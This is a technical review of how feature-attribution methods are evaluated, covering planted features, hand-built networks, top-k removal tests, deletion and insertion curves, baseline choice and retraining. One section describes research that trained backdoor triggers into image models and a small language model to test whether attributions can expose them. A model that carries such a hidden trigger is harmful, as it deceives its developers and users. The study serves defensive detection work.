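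Rationale models, which first select some of the words and then classify the text from those words alone, did better. Because selecting every word would capture all the articles, Zhou and colleagues measured both precision (the share of selected words that were informative articles) and recall (the share of informative articles selected). Without decoys, both were almost perfect for nearly all the models, though one exception mostly selected the first few words of each review. With decoys, the models still selected almost only articles, but some picked decoys and missed informative articles. A reader would wrongly conclude that the decoys had influenced the prediction. The selected words can therefore be a misleading explanation even when the model classifies from them alone, because some of them may not affect the prediction.

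#### Comparing two networks

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) use a weaker reference that needs no random labels. Their benchmark, BAM, has 100,000 images, made by pasting objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. They claim only that the dog matters more to the first network than to the second, not how much it matters to either.

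They checked this by removing the objects. The object network's accuracy fell from 91% to 10%, which is chance for ten classes, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94% to 95.5%. When they replaced the scenes with grey, the scene network's accuracy fell to chance. In the appendix to an earlier version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues object that such unusual images may simply confuse a network. The objection is fair for the grey backgrounds but not for the removed objects, because removing a pasted object leaves an ordinary photograph of a scene.

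Of the methods that score pixels, GradCAM, which builds a map from the last image-processing layers of a network, showed the largest difference between the two networks. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, tended to highlight the edges of the dog regardless of how much the dog mattered.

In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a scene hardly changed the network's output. Most methods, though not GradCAM or plain gradients, still gave the dog much more attribution than the scenery behind it in over 80% of images. Yang and Kim call these false positives, but they counted only positive attributions. A dog with some pixels that raise the score and others that lower it could have large positive values and still leave the output unchanged.

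### Training in a backdoor

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule that someone trains into a model so that a particular trigger produces a particular output. It gives evaluators another planted feature, one that real attackers might use. Casper and colleagues (2023) put triggers into images and tested 16 attribution methods from Captum, a popular software library. Their reference was a mask with a value of 1 on the trigger's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and they measured the average distance between each attribution map and this mask.

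Most methods usually beat an edge detector, which finds outlines without using the model. But the only method that consistently beat a map of all zeros was a simple one from 2013, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes.

A map can score worse than a blank one and still show the trigger clearly. Suppose a trigger covers 100 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image. The blank map's total error is 100. A map with the correct value of 1 on the whole trigger and a faint 0.02 everywhere else has a total error of 198, although anyone looking at it would see the trigger at once. Another map could beat the blank one by highlighting only a single pixel of the trigger. The distance is therefore a poor measure of whether a developer would find the backdoor.

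Lee and colleagues did a similar test with a small language model, which they trained to reply with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". In the version they trained most aggressively, removing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time put all the credit on the trigger, for a score of 1.00. Shapley value sampling scored 0.67, LIME 0.37 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. Integrated Gradients may have failed because it follows a straight line between the baseline and the input, and there are no meaningful words halfway between two tokens.

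No method scored above 0.08 on a version of the model that kept more of its general abilities, even though this version also responded reliably to the trigger. This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to find backdoors with attributions, and it shows how much a benchmark score can depend on how the model was trained.

### Setting the weights by hand

An evaluator who sets a network's weights by hand doesn't have to infer what it learned. *AttributionLab* (2023) pairs synthetic images with networks built this way, and evaluators can use them to test metrics as well as attribution methods. Lee and colleagues do the same for tabular data. Each of their small networks has one type of behaviour, much as a unit test in software checks one function.

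Most reference values are the change in the output when features are replaced with zero. The table shows the mean squared error of five methods on the hand-set networks. The columns have different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Weighted sum | One feature cancels another | One feature changes another's weight | Zero has a special meaning | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
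| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient × input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

Every method in the table gives correct attributions for a weighted sum. Kernel SHAP and LIME, which fit a linear model to the network's outputs, do worse when the network is far from linear. Kernel SHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same Shapley values, so the large gaps between them must come from the estimation, which would be hard to see without a reference answer.

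Some of the other errors are disagreements about definitions. Suppose one feature would add 2 points to the score, but a second feature cancels it. The reference gives the two features 2 and −2, because it adds the cancelling feature last. Exact Shapley values average over both orders and give 1 and −1. Gradient-based methods give 0 and 0, because the cancellation makes the gradients vanish. All three pairs sum to the correct total of zero, but only the gradient-based scores give no sign of the cancellation.

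Suppose a feature equals 2 and its weight is 3 if a customer is old and 1 otherwise. For an old customer, the feature and age together add 6 points. The reference assigns all 6 to the feature, but the exact Shapley values are 4 for the feature and 2 for age. Shapley value sampling would therefore have a nonzero error against this reference even if it computed the Shapley values exactly.

The test for special zeros has a different problem. Lee and colleagues explain it with a heart rate of zero, which should be very important to a medical prediction. But their reference replaces the feature with zero, which changes nothing when the heart rate is already zero, so their formula gives zero as the correct attribution.

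The clearest success of these tests was finding a software fault. One network had features that could not affect its predictions, so they should get no credit however "importance" is defined. Every method gave them none except DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside a network with its activity on a baseline input. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to the Captum library, which applied a normalisation step in the wrong place, and the error fell to zero when they corrected it.

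### Asking people which features matter

People can also supply the reference by marking the words or regions they think justify a label. Many researchers reuse existing annotations, such as the boxes around objects in image collections. In the "pointing game", an attribution passes if its highest value falls inside the box. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) distinguishes these references from synthetic data in its catalogue of evaluation methods. Agreement with human references measures how plausible an attribution is to people rather than how faithfully it reflects the model.

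Evaluators who treat such agreement as a sign of faithfulness assume that an accurate model must use the same evidence as people. Zhou and colleagues describe how this could go wrong with X-rays from two hospitals. If the hospital that treats more cancer patients stamps the time on its images, a model may learn to look for the stamp. A radiologist would mark the tumour, so an attribution that correctly highlighted the stamp would be scored as wrong. DFKI reports a recommendation to use only images that the model classifies correctly and confidently, but this wouldn't help, since the stamp can make the model both correct and confident.

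Annotations are still useful for checking whether a model relies on appropriate evidence, but only if the evaluator already has good reason to trust the attribution method. Comparing attributions with the annotations was supposed to provide that reason.

### From masks to values, and from toy models to real ones

Boxes, planted regions and triggers are all masks. They mark which features matter, but not how much or in which direction. Suppose the mask contains the first two of four features. The attributions (5, 4, 0, 0), (5, −4, 0, 0) and (−100, 1, 0, 0) all have the right top-2 set by absolute value and put 100% of their attribution inside the mask. We can use a mask to detect an attribution that highlights the wrong place, but not to determine which of these three vectors is correct. Coefficients, Shapley values and hand-set networks can provide reference values, but only for models that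 are small or simple enough.

A mask can also describe the data rather than the model. Lee and colleagues trained image networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds, with the shape as the mask. When each shape appeared equally often on every background, about 95% of the attribution for a convolutional network fell on the shape. When certain shapes usually came with certain backgrounds, this dropped to about 50%, probably because the network had learned to use the background and the attribution methods correctly reflected this. For a vision transformer, the figure was about 70% even with balanced backgrounds. We can't tell from the mask whether the network or the attribution methods caused this lower figure.

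Nobody has yet shown how to apply results from these benchmarks to a model in use. Liu and colleagues describe a trade-off between realistic data and a known answer. Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, even if passing guarantees nothing. This is reasonable, but a result from Lee and colleagues goes against it. When one feature cancelled another, the error of Integrated Gradients was 0.175 on the hand-set network and 0.060 on a network that had learned the same task from data. They suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients vanish. A method can therefore fail a simple test because of how someone built the network.

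As a partial solution, Zhou and colleagues suggest that before developers explain their real model, they plant a known feature in their own data, train a similar model that has to use it, and check that the attribution method finds it. This "dry run" keeps the type of network and most of the data realistic. But random labels force the practice model to depend on a single strong feature, whereas a real one may combine hundreds of weak ones. In the bird experiments, the results also depended heavily on the type of alteration, so a method that finds a planted watermark may miss a blurred edge in the same type of network. Developers also can't plant an artefact that they haven't thought of.

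## Scoring an attribution by its top-k features

An evaluator of a deployed model usually has no planted feature to look for and no weights simple enough to read, but can still query the model. The usual substitute for ground truth is to remove or keep the top-k features, which requires only queries. Sarpong and Commey consider it an advantage that this kind of test needs no annotation from outside the model.

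### Why evaluators use the top of the list

Different attribution methods produce values in different units. LIME's values are coefficients, while SHAP's are contributions to the score, so a value of 0.3 doesn't mean the same thing in each. Ranking the features by their values removes the units, so an evaluator can apply the same test to the top k features from every method.

A set of features is also easier to check than a value. If two features mattered most, removing them should usually change the score more than removing two others would, and the evaluator can test this by querying the model. Checking that missed payments contributed exactly −1.2 points requires first defining "contributed". Testing one set also takes only one extra query, while removing each pixel of a 224 by 224 image in turn takes 50,176.

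Practitioners also tend to focus on the top features. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-four said that values from different methods are not directly comparable. The set of top features was "the most critical piece of information" for 21 of them, and they typically looked at the top 5 to 10 features for each prediction.

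The interviews were about how to recognise a disagreement between two methods, so they don't show that attribution values are useless within one explanation. The sign of each top feature was also critical to 19 interviewees, and 18 paid close attention to the order. One described two explanations of the same loan denial, where a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one and against it in the other. Both explanations could have the same top-k set by absolute value. The interviews therefore support testing the top features, but give little reason to ignore their signs, order and values.

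Sometimes the user receives only a short list of features. American creditors who turn down an applicant must tell her the "principal reasons", as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) describe in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The bank from the loan example would send its applicant a few reasons rather than the full attribution vector.

### Removing the top features, or keeping only them

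A model with four features is enough to show how the tests work. Let the score be

s(x) = 5x₁ + 3x₂ + 1.5x₃ + 0.5x₄

and let every feature equal 1, with a baseline of zero. The score is 10 at the input and 0 at the baseline. Suppose three methods give these attributions:

- A = (5, 3, 1.5, 0.5)
- B = (9.7, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05)
- C = (3, 5, 1.5, 0.5)

A lists the actual contributions relative to this baseline. B gives almost all the credit to x₁, and C swaps the values of x₁ and x₂. All three sum to 10, so they satisfy additive completeness.

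The two most common tests are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. With Sₖ for the top-k set, they are

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without Sₖ)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(Sₖ alone)

Comprehensiveness is high when removing the top features lowers the score a lot, and sufficiency is low when the top features alone nearly reproduce the score. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) defined both measures this way for text in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets. There, s is the probability of the predicted class, and "removing" a word means deleting it. For images and tables, evaluators replace removed features with baseline values.

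In the example, removing x₁ and x₂ leaves a score of 2, so comprehensiveness at k = 2 is 10 − 2 = 8. Keeping only x₁ and x₂ gives a score of 8, so sufficiency is 10 − 8 = 2. A, B and C all get these values because they have the same top-2 set.

The two numbers add up to 10 here because the model adds up its features, so the remaining features account for whatever the top set doesn't. For such a model, the tests always agree about which of two sets is better. But Shanklin and colleagues prove that when features interact, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

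A sufficiency score depends on the model as well as the attribution, so it can improve even when the chosen features are no better. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) adjusted the outputs of a brain-scan classifier and found that LIME and SHAP then had lower (better) sufficiency. They describe the result as "more accurate feature importance scores". But their adjustment trains the classifier to give the same answer for a partly blanked image as for the full one, which would tend to lower sufficiency for almost any set of features, including a random one. Even when the model is fixed, attributions with equal sufficiency can have very different values, as A, B and C show.

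#### Signed or absolute values

An evaluator also has to decide whether to rank features by signed value or by absolute value. Krishna and colleagues use absolute value, while *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) ranks features with negative values at the bottom.

For the refused loan applicant, the comprehensiveness of the same attribution vector depends heavily on whether the evaluator sorts features by signed or absolute value. If the bank explains the log-odds of refusal, SHAP's signed top-2 set is missed payments and years in job, and replacing both with their averages lowers the score by 1.5. The top-2 set by absolute value is missed payments and income, and replacing these lowers the score by only 0.7, because an average income would make a refusal more likely.

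#### Adding noise instead of removing features

The *OpenXAI* benchmark includes a gentler pair of tests. Agarwal and colleagues leave every feature in place and add a small amount of random noise to some of them. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the average size of the change when the noise goes on the top-k features, and the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the same average when it goes on all the others:

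PGI = average of |s(x) − s(x with noise on Sₖ)|

PGU = average of |s(x) − s(x with noise on the other features)|

A higher PGI and a lower PGU are better. In the four-feature example, independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a PGI of 0.47 and a PGU of 0.13 at k = 2, again for all three attributions.

Adding small noise to features favours different attributions than removing features does. In a linear model, noise on a feature changes the score by the noise times the coefficient, whatever the feature's value. PGI should therefore favour methods that rank features by their gradients, and it did in the experiments. On the logistic regression model of homeowners' credit, gradients had a PGI of 0.076, compared with 0.045 for SHAP and 0.039 for random values. SHAP had scored badly against the model's coefficients for the same reason, so its low PGI is not independent evidence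 that it is unfaithful.

### Scoring the whole order

The tests so far need a value of k, which the attribution vector doesn't determine. DeYoung and colleagues set k to the average number of words that people had marked as evidence in each dataset. To avoid relying on one k, researchers often remove the features one after another and plot the score as it falls.

This idea is older than comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Bach and colleagues had tested attributions for black-and-white images by flipping single pixels, an approach now known as pixel flipping. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the squares with random values, starting with the one that had the highest attribution. After 100 squares, or 15.7% of the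 image, they stopped. Their summary measure is the average drop in the score, which they also averaged over images:

average drop = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [s(x) − s(x without Sₖ)]

Each term is the comprehensiveness at one k, with squares as the features. The term for k = 0 is always zero because no squares have been changed yet.

Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score among the pixels by passing it backwards through the network, had the largest average drop on all three. Maps based on the size of the gradient did worse than a random order on one collection. Samek and colleagues point out that gradients measure something slightly different, which is how small changes would affect the score. Gradients did well on PGI and badly here, probably mainly because PGI changes the features only slightly,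 while this test destroys them.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave the curves their current names in *RISE*. The deletion curve plots the probability of the predicted class as pixels are removed, most important first. The insertion curve plots it as pixels are added to an empty or blurred image in the same order. A good attribution should make the deletion curve fall quickly and the insertion curve rise quickly, so a smaller area under the deletion curve and a larger area under the insertion curve are better.

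The deletion test is meant to evaluate attributions without relying on people's opinions. An attribution that highlights the road beneath a car scores poorly against a box drawn around the car, but it scores well on the deletion test if removing the road lowers the network's confidence.

In the four-feature example, attribution A gives the removal order x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄. Removing the features in that order lowers the score from 10 to 5, then 2, 0.5 and 0, and the mean of these last four scores is 1.875. B gives the same order, so it has the same mean. C puts x₂ first, and removing it leaves a score of 7 instead of 5, which raises the mean to 2.375.

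| | A = (5, 3, 1.5, 0.5) | B = (9.7, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05) | C = (3, 5, 1.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness at k = 2 (higher is better) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Sufficiency at k = 2 (lower is better) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean score during deletion (lower is better) | 1.875 | 1.875 | 2.375 |
| Mean score during insertion (higher is better) | 8.125 | 8.125 | 7.625 |

The curves detect that C has its first two features in the wrong order, but they can't distinguish A from B, even though B gives x₁ nearly twice its actual contribution. By these measures C is the worst of the three, although its values for x₃ and x₄ are exactly right and B's are not.

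#### Comparing with a random order

A score such as 2.375 is hard to interpret without knowing what a useless attribution would score. Removing the four features in random order gives an average of 3.75, and removing them in exactly the wrong order gives 5.625, so C is much closer to the best possible score than to the random average.

Real models need the same comparison. In *ERASER*, DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averaged the results, then did the same with random word scores. The table shows some of their results for movie reviews, where the model predicts whether the review is positive, and for e-SNLI, where it predicts whether one sentence follows from another.

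| Word scores from | Movie reviews: comprehensiveness | Movie reviews: sufficiency | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME did best in every column. Its sufficiency of 0.389 on e-SNLI was better than the scores for random words and for the words with the most attention, though it would look poor on its own, since the model lost much of its confidence when it was given only LIME's top words. On movie reviews, attention agreed better than LIME with the words that people had marked as evidence, even though removing LIME's words affected the model more. The removal tests were meant to expose this difference between plausibility and faithfulness.

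Sufficiency can also be negative. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME averaged −0.154, which means that the model was more confident with only the top words than with the whole passage. This is an excellent score by the usual convention, but we can't tell from the score alone whether LIME found the decisive words or the model becomes overconfident when given fragments.

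Researchers still use these curves. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) describes deletion and insertion as "established metrics" and reports that SHAP's average insertion score was worse than that of random attributions. Readers have to check whether a higher or lower score is better, though. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of a text's tokens at a time and plots how often the predicted class changes, rather than its probability, so a larger area under its deletion curve is better.

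Gevaert and colleagues use a related measure, the number of top features they have to remove before the model changes its prediction. A smaller number is better. They look for a changed prediction because a removal might hardly change the score of the predicted class but greatly raise the score of another. This gives a value of k for each input instead of requiring one in advance, but the measure too depends only on the order of the features.

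### Comparing the top features with a reference

When a reference answer exists, evaluators can compare its top-k set with the attribution's and needn't query the model at all. Krishna and colleagues defined four measures for this, originally to find out how far two methods disagree. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top-k features that two lists have in common:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k sets) / k

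Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign. Signed rank agreement requires both.

These measures can differ widely on the same pair of explanations, as the loan applicant's case shows. SHAP's top three features by absolute value are missed payments, income and debt share, in that order. For gradient times input, they are income, missed payments and debt share. The two sets are identical, so feature agreement is 1. Only debt share has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 1/3. Debt share is also the only feature whose sign differs, so sign agreement is 2/3. Signed rank agreement is 0 because no feature matches in both position and sign.

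Agarwal and colleagues used all four measures to compare attributions with the coefficients of their logistic regression models, and combined the results over every possible k. The measures capture some of the information that a set of features alone leaves out, including the signs that the data scientists cared about, but they still ignore sizes. With A as the reference, B scores a perfect 1 on all four measures at every k, while C has a feature agreement of 0 at k = 1 and 1 at every larger k. Yet B is further from A than C is, which an evaluator who had A could have found by subtracting the vectors. Comparing only the top features makes sense when the reference is itself a set, or when its units differ from those of the attribution.

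### Why a curve still sees only a ranking

A curve uses much more of an attribution than a test at one k does. Four features can be ordered in 24 ways, and 4 of those orders put x₁ and x₂ in the top two places. Comprehensiveness at k = 2 is 8 for all 4 of these orders, while the mean of the deletion curve is different for each. But the curve depends only on the order, so it is the same for the infinitely many attribution vectors that rank the features the same way.

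Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, make the connection between curves and top-k sets explicit. A point on the insertion curve is the model's output when it receives only the k most important features, so for d features the area under the curve is

insertion area = (1/d) × Σₖ₌₁ᵈ s(Sₖ alone)

This is an average of top-k scores, one for each k. Sufficiency is s(x) minus the same output, so the area equals s(x) minus the average sufficiency. For attribution A, the sufficiencies are 5, 2, 0.5 and 0. Their average is 1.875, and 10 − 1.875 gives the insertion mean of 8.125 in the table. Likewise, the deletion mean is s(x) minus the average comprehensiveness.

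These formulas use the attribution values only to rank the features, which determines the members of each Sₖ. Earlier researchers built this reliance on order into their definitions. Samek and colleagues define a heatmap as "an ordered set of locations in the image", and DeYoung and colleagues say that their averaged measures "score a particular token ordering".

Reporting both the insertion and deletion curves doesn't recover the attribution values, because both curves use only the order of the features. Møller and colleagues define their deletion curve by removing the least important features first. This produces the same partly empty inputs as inserting the most important features first, but in reverse, so with the same baseline the deletion area adds no information to the insertion area. The more common deletion curve, which removes the most important features first, does test different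 inputs. In practice, evaluators often use different baselines for the two curves, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of baseline can change which attribution method scores best.

#### Training an attribution to score well

The area is an average over k, so Møller and colleagues can estimate it from randomly chosen values of k without computing the whole curve. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, their error bound implies that an estimate from 200 random values of k will be within 0.1 of the true area at least 96% of the time, however many pixels the image has.

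Ra-NEM uses the same idea to train a network that produces attributions. At each training step, the network assigns a value to every pixel, and the training program picks a random k and keeps roughly the top k pixels. The network learns to choose pixels that preserve the original model's output. Selecting the top k normally gives no usable gradient, so the program adds random noise to the values before sorting them and uses a smooth approximation of the selection. Ra-NEM had better insertion and deletion scores on average than the methods it was compared with. *Learn to Rank* (2026) also trains attributions directly on the insertion and deletion curves.

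This is a sensible way to find a good ranking, if one exists. A single order gives the best possible set at every k only when each best set contains all the smaller best sets. But the training gives the values no meaning as contributions to the score. Ra-NEM uses them to draw a random order in which pixels with higher values are more likely to come first, and only the differences between values affect the draw. Adding 100 to every pixel's value would leave the training objective and both curves unchanged, but in a 224 by 224 image it would add about 5 million to the sum of the attributions.

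## Choosing how to remove features

Top-k tests and deletion curves require the evaluator to decide what "removing" a feature means. In a photograph, the evaluator can black out pixels, shuffle them, or replace them with the dataset's average colour or with noise. In a text, the evaluator can delete words or replace them with a placeholder. The choice does not change the model or the attribution values, but it can change which attribution method scores best.

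### One linear model, two winners

The earlier model s = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5) shows this. The gradient, (3, 1), ranks x₁ first, while gradient times input, (3, 5), ranks x₂ first. An evaluator who removes features by setting them to zero will prefer gradient times input, because its values equal the resulting drops in the score.

Suppose the evaluator instead adds random noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to one feature at a time. Adding noise to x₁ changes the score by 1.5 on average, and adding it to x₂ changes the score by 0.5, a ratio of 3 to 1. Like the prediction gap measures in *OpenXAI*, this test favours the gradient.

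In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues state two such propositions about linear models. First, gradient times input gets the best possible deletion score when removed features are set to zero. Integrated Gradients from zero and occlusion, which removes one feature at a time and records the change, score equally well because all three methods rank a linear model's features in the same order. Second, the plain gradient is optimal when removal means adding uniform noise between 0 and 1.

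The first proposition is correct, but the second doesn't hold for the deletion score defined in their appendix. That score is the sum of the model's outputs after each removal, and lower is better. With zeroing, removing x₂ first leaves outputs of 3 and then 0, for a total of 3, while removing x₁ first leaves 5 and then 0, for a total of 5. So x₂ should be removed first, which matches the order given by gradient times input. Replacing features with noise between 0 and 1 instead raises this model's output. Starting with x₁ gives average outputs of 9.5 and 10, for a total of 19.5, and starting with x₂ gives 8.5 and 10, for a total of 18.5. The order that starts with x₂ again has the lower total, and it is the reverse of the gradient's order.

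The proposition would hold if the noise ranged from −1 to 0, or if the evaluator measured the size of the change regardless of direction. The broader point doesn't depend on noise, because the gradient's order wins the deletion test with the earlier baseline of (0, 4) instead of (0, 0).

### Eleven baselines on an image network

Nobody can work out the best order by hand for a deep network, so Picard and colleagues tested the baseline's effect experimentally. They applied more than 15 attribution methods to a ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and computed deletion scores on more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Their 11 baselines included black, the average colour of the dataset or of the image, two kinds of noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies.

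The ranking of the methods changed so much from one baseline to another that the researchers call deletion unreliable for comparing methods. Someone who wanted a particular method to rank first could try several baselines and publish only the results from the one that favoured it. Rankings on a vision transformer, a different type of image network, were just as unstable.

The noise proposition can't explain these results, even in a corrected form, because the noise baselines in the experiments replace pixels instead of adding noise to them. In the two-feature example, replacing x₁ with noise between 0 and 1 lowers the score by 1.5 on average, and replacing x₂ lowers it by 4.5 on average, so the features rank in the same order as with zeroing.

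A more likely cause is that an area that looks empty to people may not be neutral for the network. When Picard and colleagues gave the ResNet50 images made up entirely of a baseline, it confidently predicted a class for most of them. Replacing part of a photograph with a baseline can therefore add evidence for one class while removing evidence for another, and the amount added depends on the baseline used.

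Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to reduce this dependence. Picard and colleagues tried the combined score with 10 baselines and 12 attribution methods, and the ranking still changed with the baseline. They suspect that the earlier tests looked stable because those tests used only baselines that removed little information.

### Why insertion looks more stable

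On the ResNet50, insertion rankings changed much less than deletion rankings did when the baseline changed. Picard and colleagues argue that this stability has a bad cause, which makes it a weaker reason to prefer insertion.

The insertion test starts from an image that is all baseline, and most of its early images are unlike anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues measured this as the distance from the network's internal representation of each image to its nearest representation of a known image. On average, about 80% of the area under the insertion curve came from images that were far off-distribution, while about 80% of the area under the deletion curve came from images that were still close to normal photographs.

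An attribution method can therefore get a good insertion score by first restoring the pixels that most quickly make the image resemble the network's training images. If the same methods do this quickly from every baseline, the ranking of methods will be stable, but it won't reliably show which methods identify the pixels that mattered in the original photograph.

However, even when most of the area under the deletion curve comes from images near the data, the ranking of methods can depend on images far from it. Suppose the model's scores are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.3 under one method, and 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 under another, as an evaluator removes more pixels. Most of the area comes from the first two steps in both cases, but the whole difference between the methods comes from the third, where the image is least normal. Insertion isn't always stable either, since its rankings varied more with the baseline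 on the vision transformer.

### Removing information without leaving the data

A good baseline should remove the information in the chosen pixels and keep the image close to the training data. Picard and colleagues measured information removal by how far the network's class scores fell, and closeness to the training data by nearest-neighbour distance. Among the standard baselines, the ones that removed more information also produced images further from the training data. Shuffling pixels locally, for example, keeps the colours and much of the texture, so some of the evidence remains.

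Software that fills gaps in photographs produces realistic-looking results, but it can cause a correct attribution to score badly. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, an example that goes back to Ribeiro and colleagues. A correct attribution highlights the snow, so the evaluator removes it. The software then fills the gap to match the rest of the image, a dog in a snowy scene, and so puts the snow back. The network's score hardly changes, which counts against the attribution. Picard and colleagues also show an example in which removing two very different sets of pixels led to nearly identical reconstructions, so both sets would get similar deletion scores.

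One proposed baseline is an image optimised for the network under test. It brings the activity in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, so that the final layer has almost nothing to base a prediction on. This baseline removed information more efficiently than the standard ones while staying closer to the training data.

This method also has drawbacks. The evaluator needs access to the network's internals and has to run a new search for every network, and the search may not find the best image. The zero target also applies to an image that consists entirely of baseline, whereas a deletion test mostly uses mixtures of baseline and photograph. A patch of a neutral image may not stay neutral when it sits beside part of a photograph.

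### Calibrating the model's answers

Removing features can bias a model towards a particular answer. Sridhar and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they black out parts of the scan away from the tumour, the classifier's answer changes to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. An evaluator who saw only the change in score would conclude that the blacked-out parts contained evidence of a tumour.

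This systematic shift is called missingness bias. Sridhar and colleagues measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on complete inputs and on inputs with randomly chosen features removed. If p(c) is the share of predictions for class c on complete inputs and q(c) is the share after removal, then

missingness bias = Σ q(c) × log(q(c) / p(c))

where the sum runs over all classes. Suppose the model predicts "tumour" for half of the complete scans but for only 10% of the partly blacked-out ones. The bias is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The bias is zero when the shares match. This is a weak requirement, because a model that swapped its answers on equal numbers of healthy and sick patients would meet it.

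Sridhar and colleagues' remedy, MCal, corrects the model's output without changing the model. It replaces the list of class scores z with Wz + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. MCal fits W and b so that the corrected output for an incomplete input matches the model's original output for the complete one. If blacking out half of a scan usually raises the score for "healthy" by 2 points, the correction can subtract 2. Because the bias varies with the share of features removed, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each share.

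On tabular breast cancer data, MCal reduced the bias from 0.102 to 0.00002. Retraining the model on incomplete inputs reduced it to 0.0057, while using the model's built-in way of handling missing values raised it to 0.213. Retraining outperformed MCal on the brain scans, but it takes far more computing and is impossible for anyone who can only send queries to the model.

MCal still needs the class scores, which some commercial models don't provide. It also overfits easily when there are many classes, since a correction for 1,000 classes has about a million parameters.

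A deeper problem is that the fitting program removes features at random, so it sometimes blacks out the tumour itself and still fits the correction to give the answer "tumour". The correction can then hide a real loss of evidence along with the bias. The corrected model also differs from the original, so explanations of it apply to the system in use only if that system includes the correction.

### Retraining after removal

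Evaluators can also train a model on incomplete inputs so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known version, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). An evaluator computes attributions for every image in the training and test sets and replaces each image's top-ranked pixels with the average colour. The evaluator then trains a network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better attribution method, because the removed pixels must have contained more of the useful information.

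One of their experiments strongly supports retraining. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet image. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Lost information therefore explains less than a fifth of the original fall, and the rest came from the images being unlike those the network was trained on.

Hooker and colleagues then compared 18 attribution methods on three collections of photographs, which required training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets. Gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random choice of pixels, and usually worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute attributions for many noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared attributions, while VarGrad takes the variance of the attributions.

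#### The new model may use something else

Retraining produces a different network from the one whose predictions the attributions explain. Zhou and colleagues point out that this can be a problem when two features are equally informative. In the earlier example, the model uses x₁ and ignores its exact copy, x₂, so an attribution of (1, 0) is correct. But after the evaluator removes x₁, the new model can learn to use x₂ and be just as accurate, so the correct attribution gets no credit under ROAR. An attribution of (0.5, 0.5) would score better at k = 2 than one that ranked an irrelevant third feature second, even though the original model never used x₂.

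Hooker and colleagues recognised that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a feature is removed. They suggest removing different shares of the features and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy. This can show that a group of features is redundant, but it can't show which of them the original model relied on.

#### The shape of the removed area

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the pattern of removed pixels. For example, in a task where the network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, a good attribution highlights the object, and the evaluator paints over it. The new network can then get every answer right by finding the painted area, so ROAR scores the attribution as if it had missed the important pixels.

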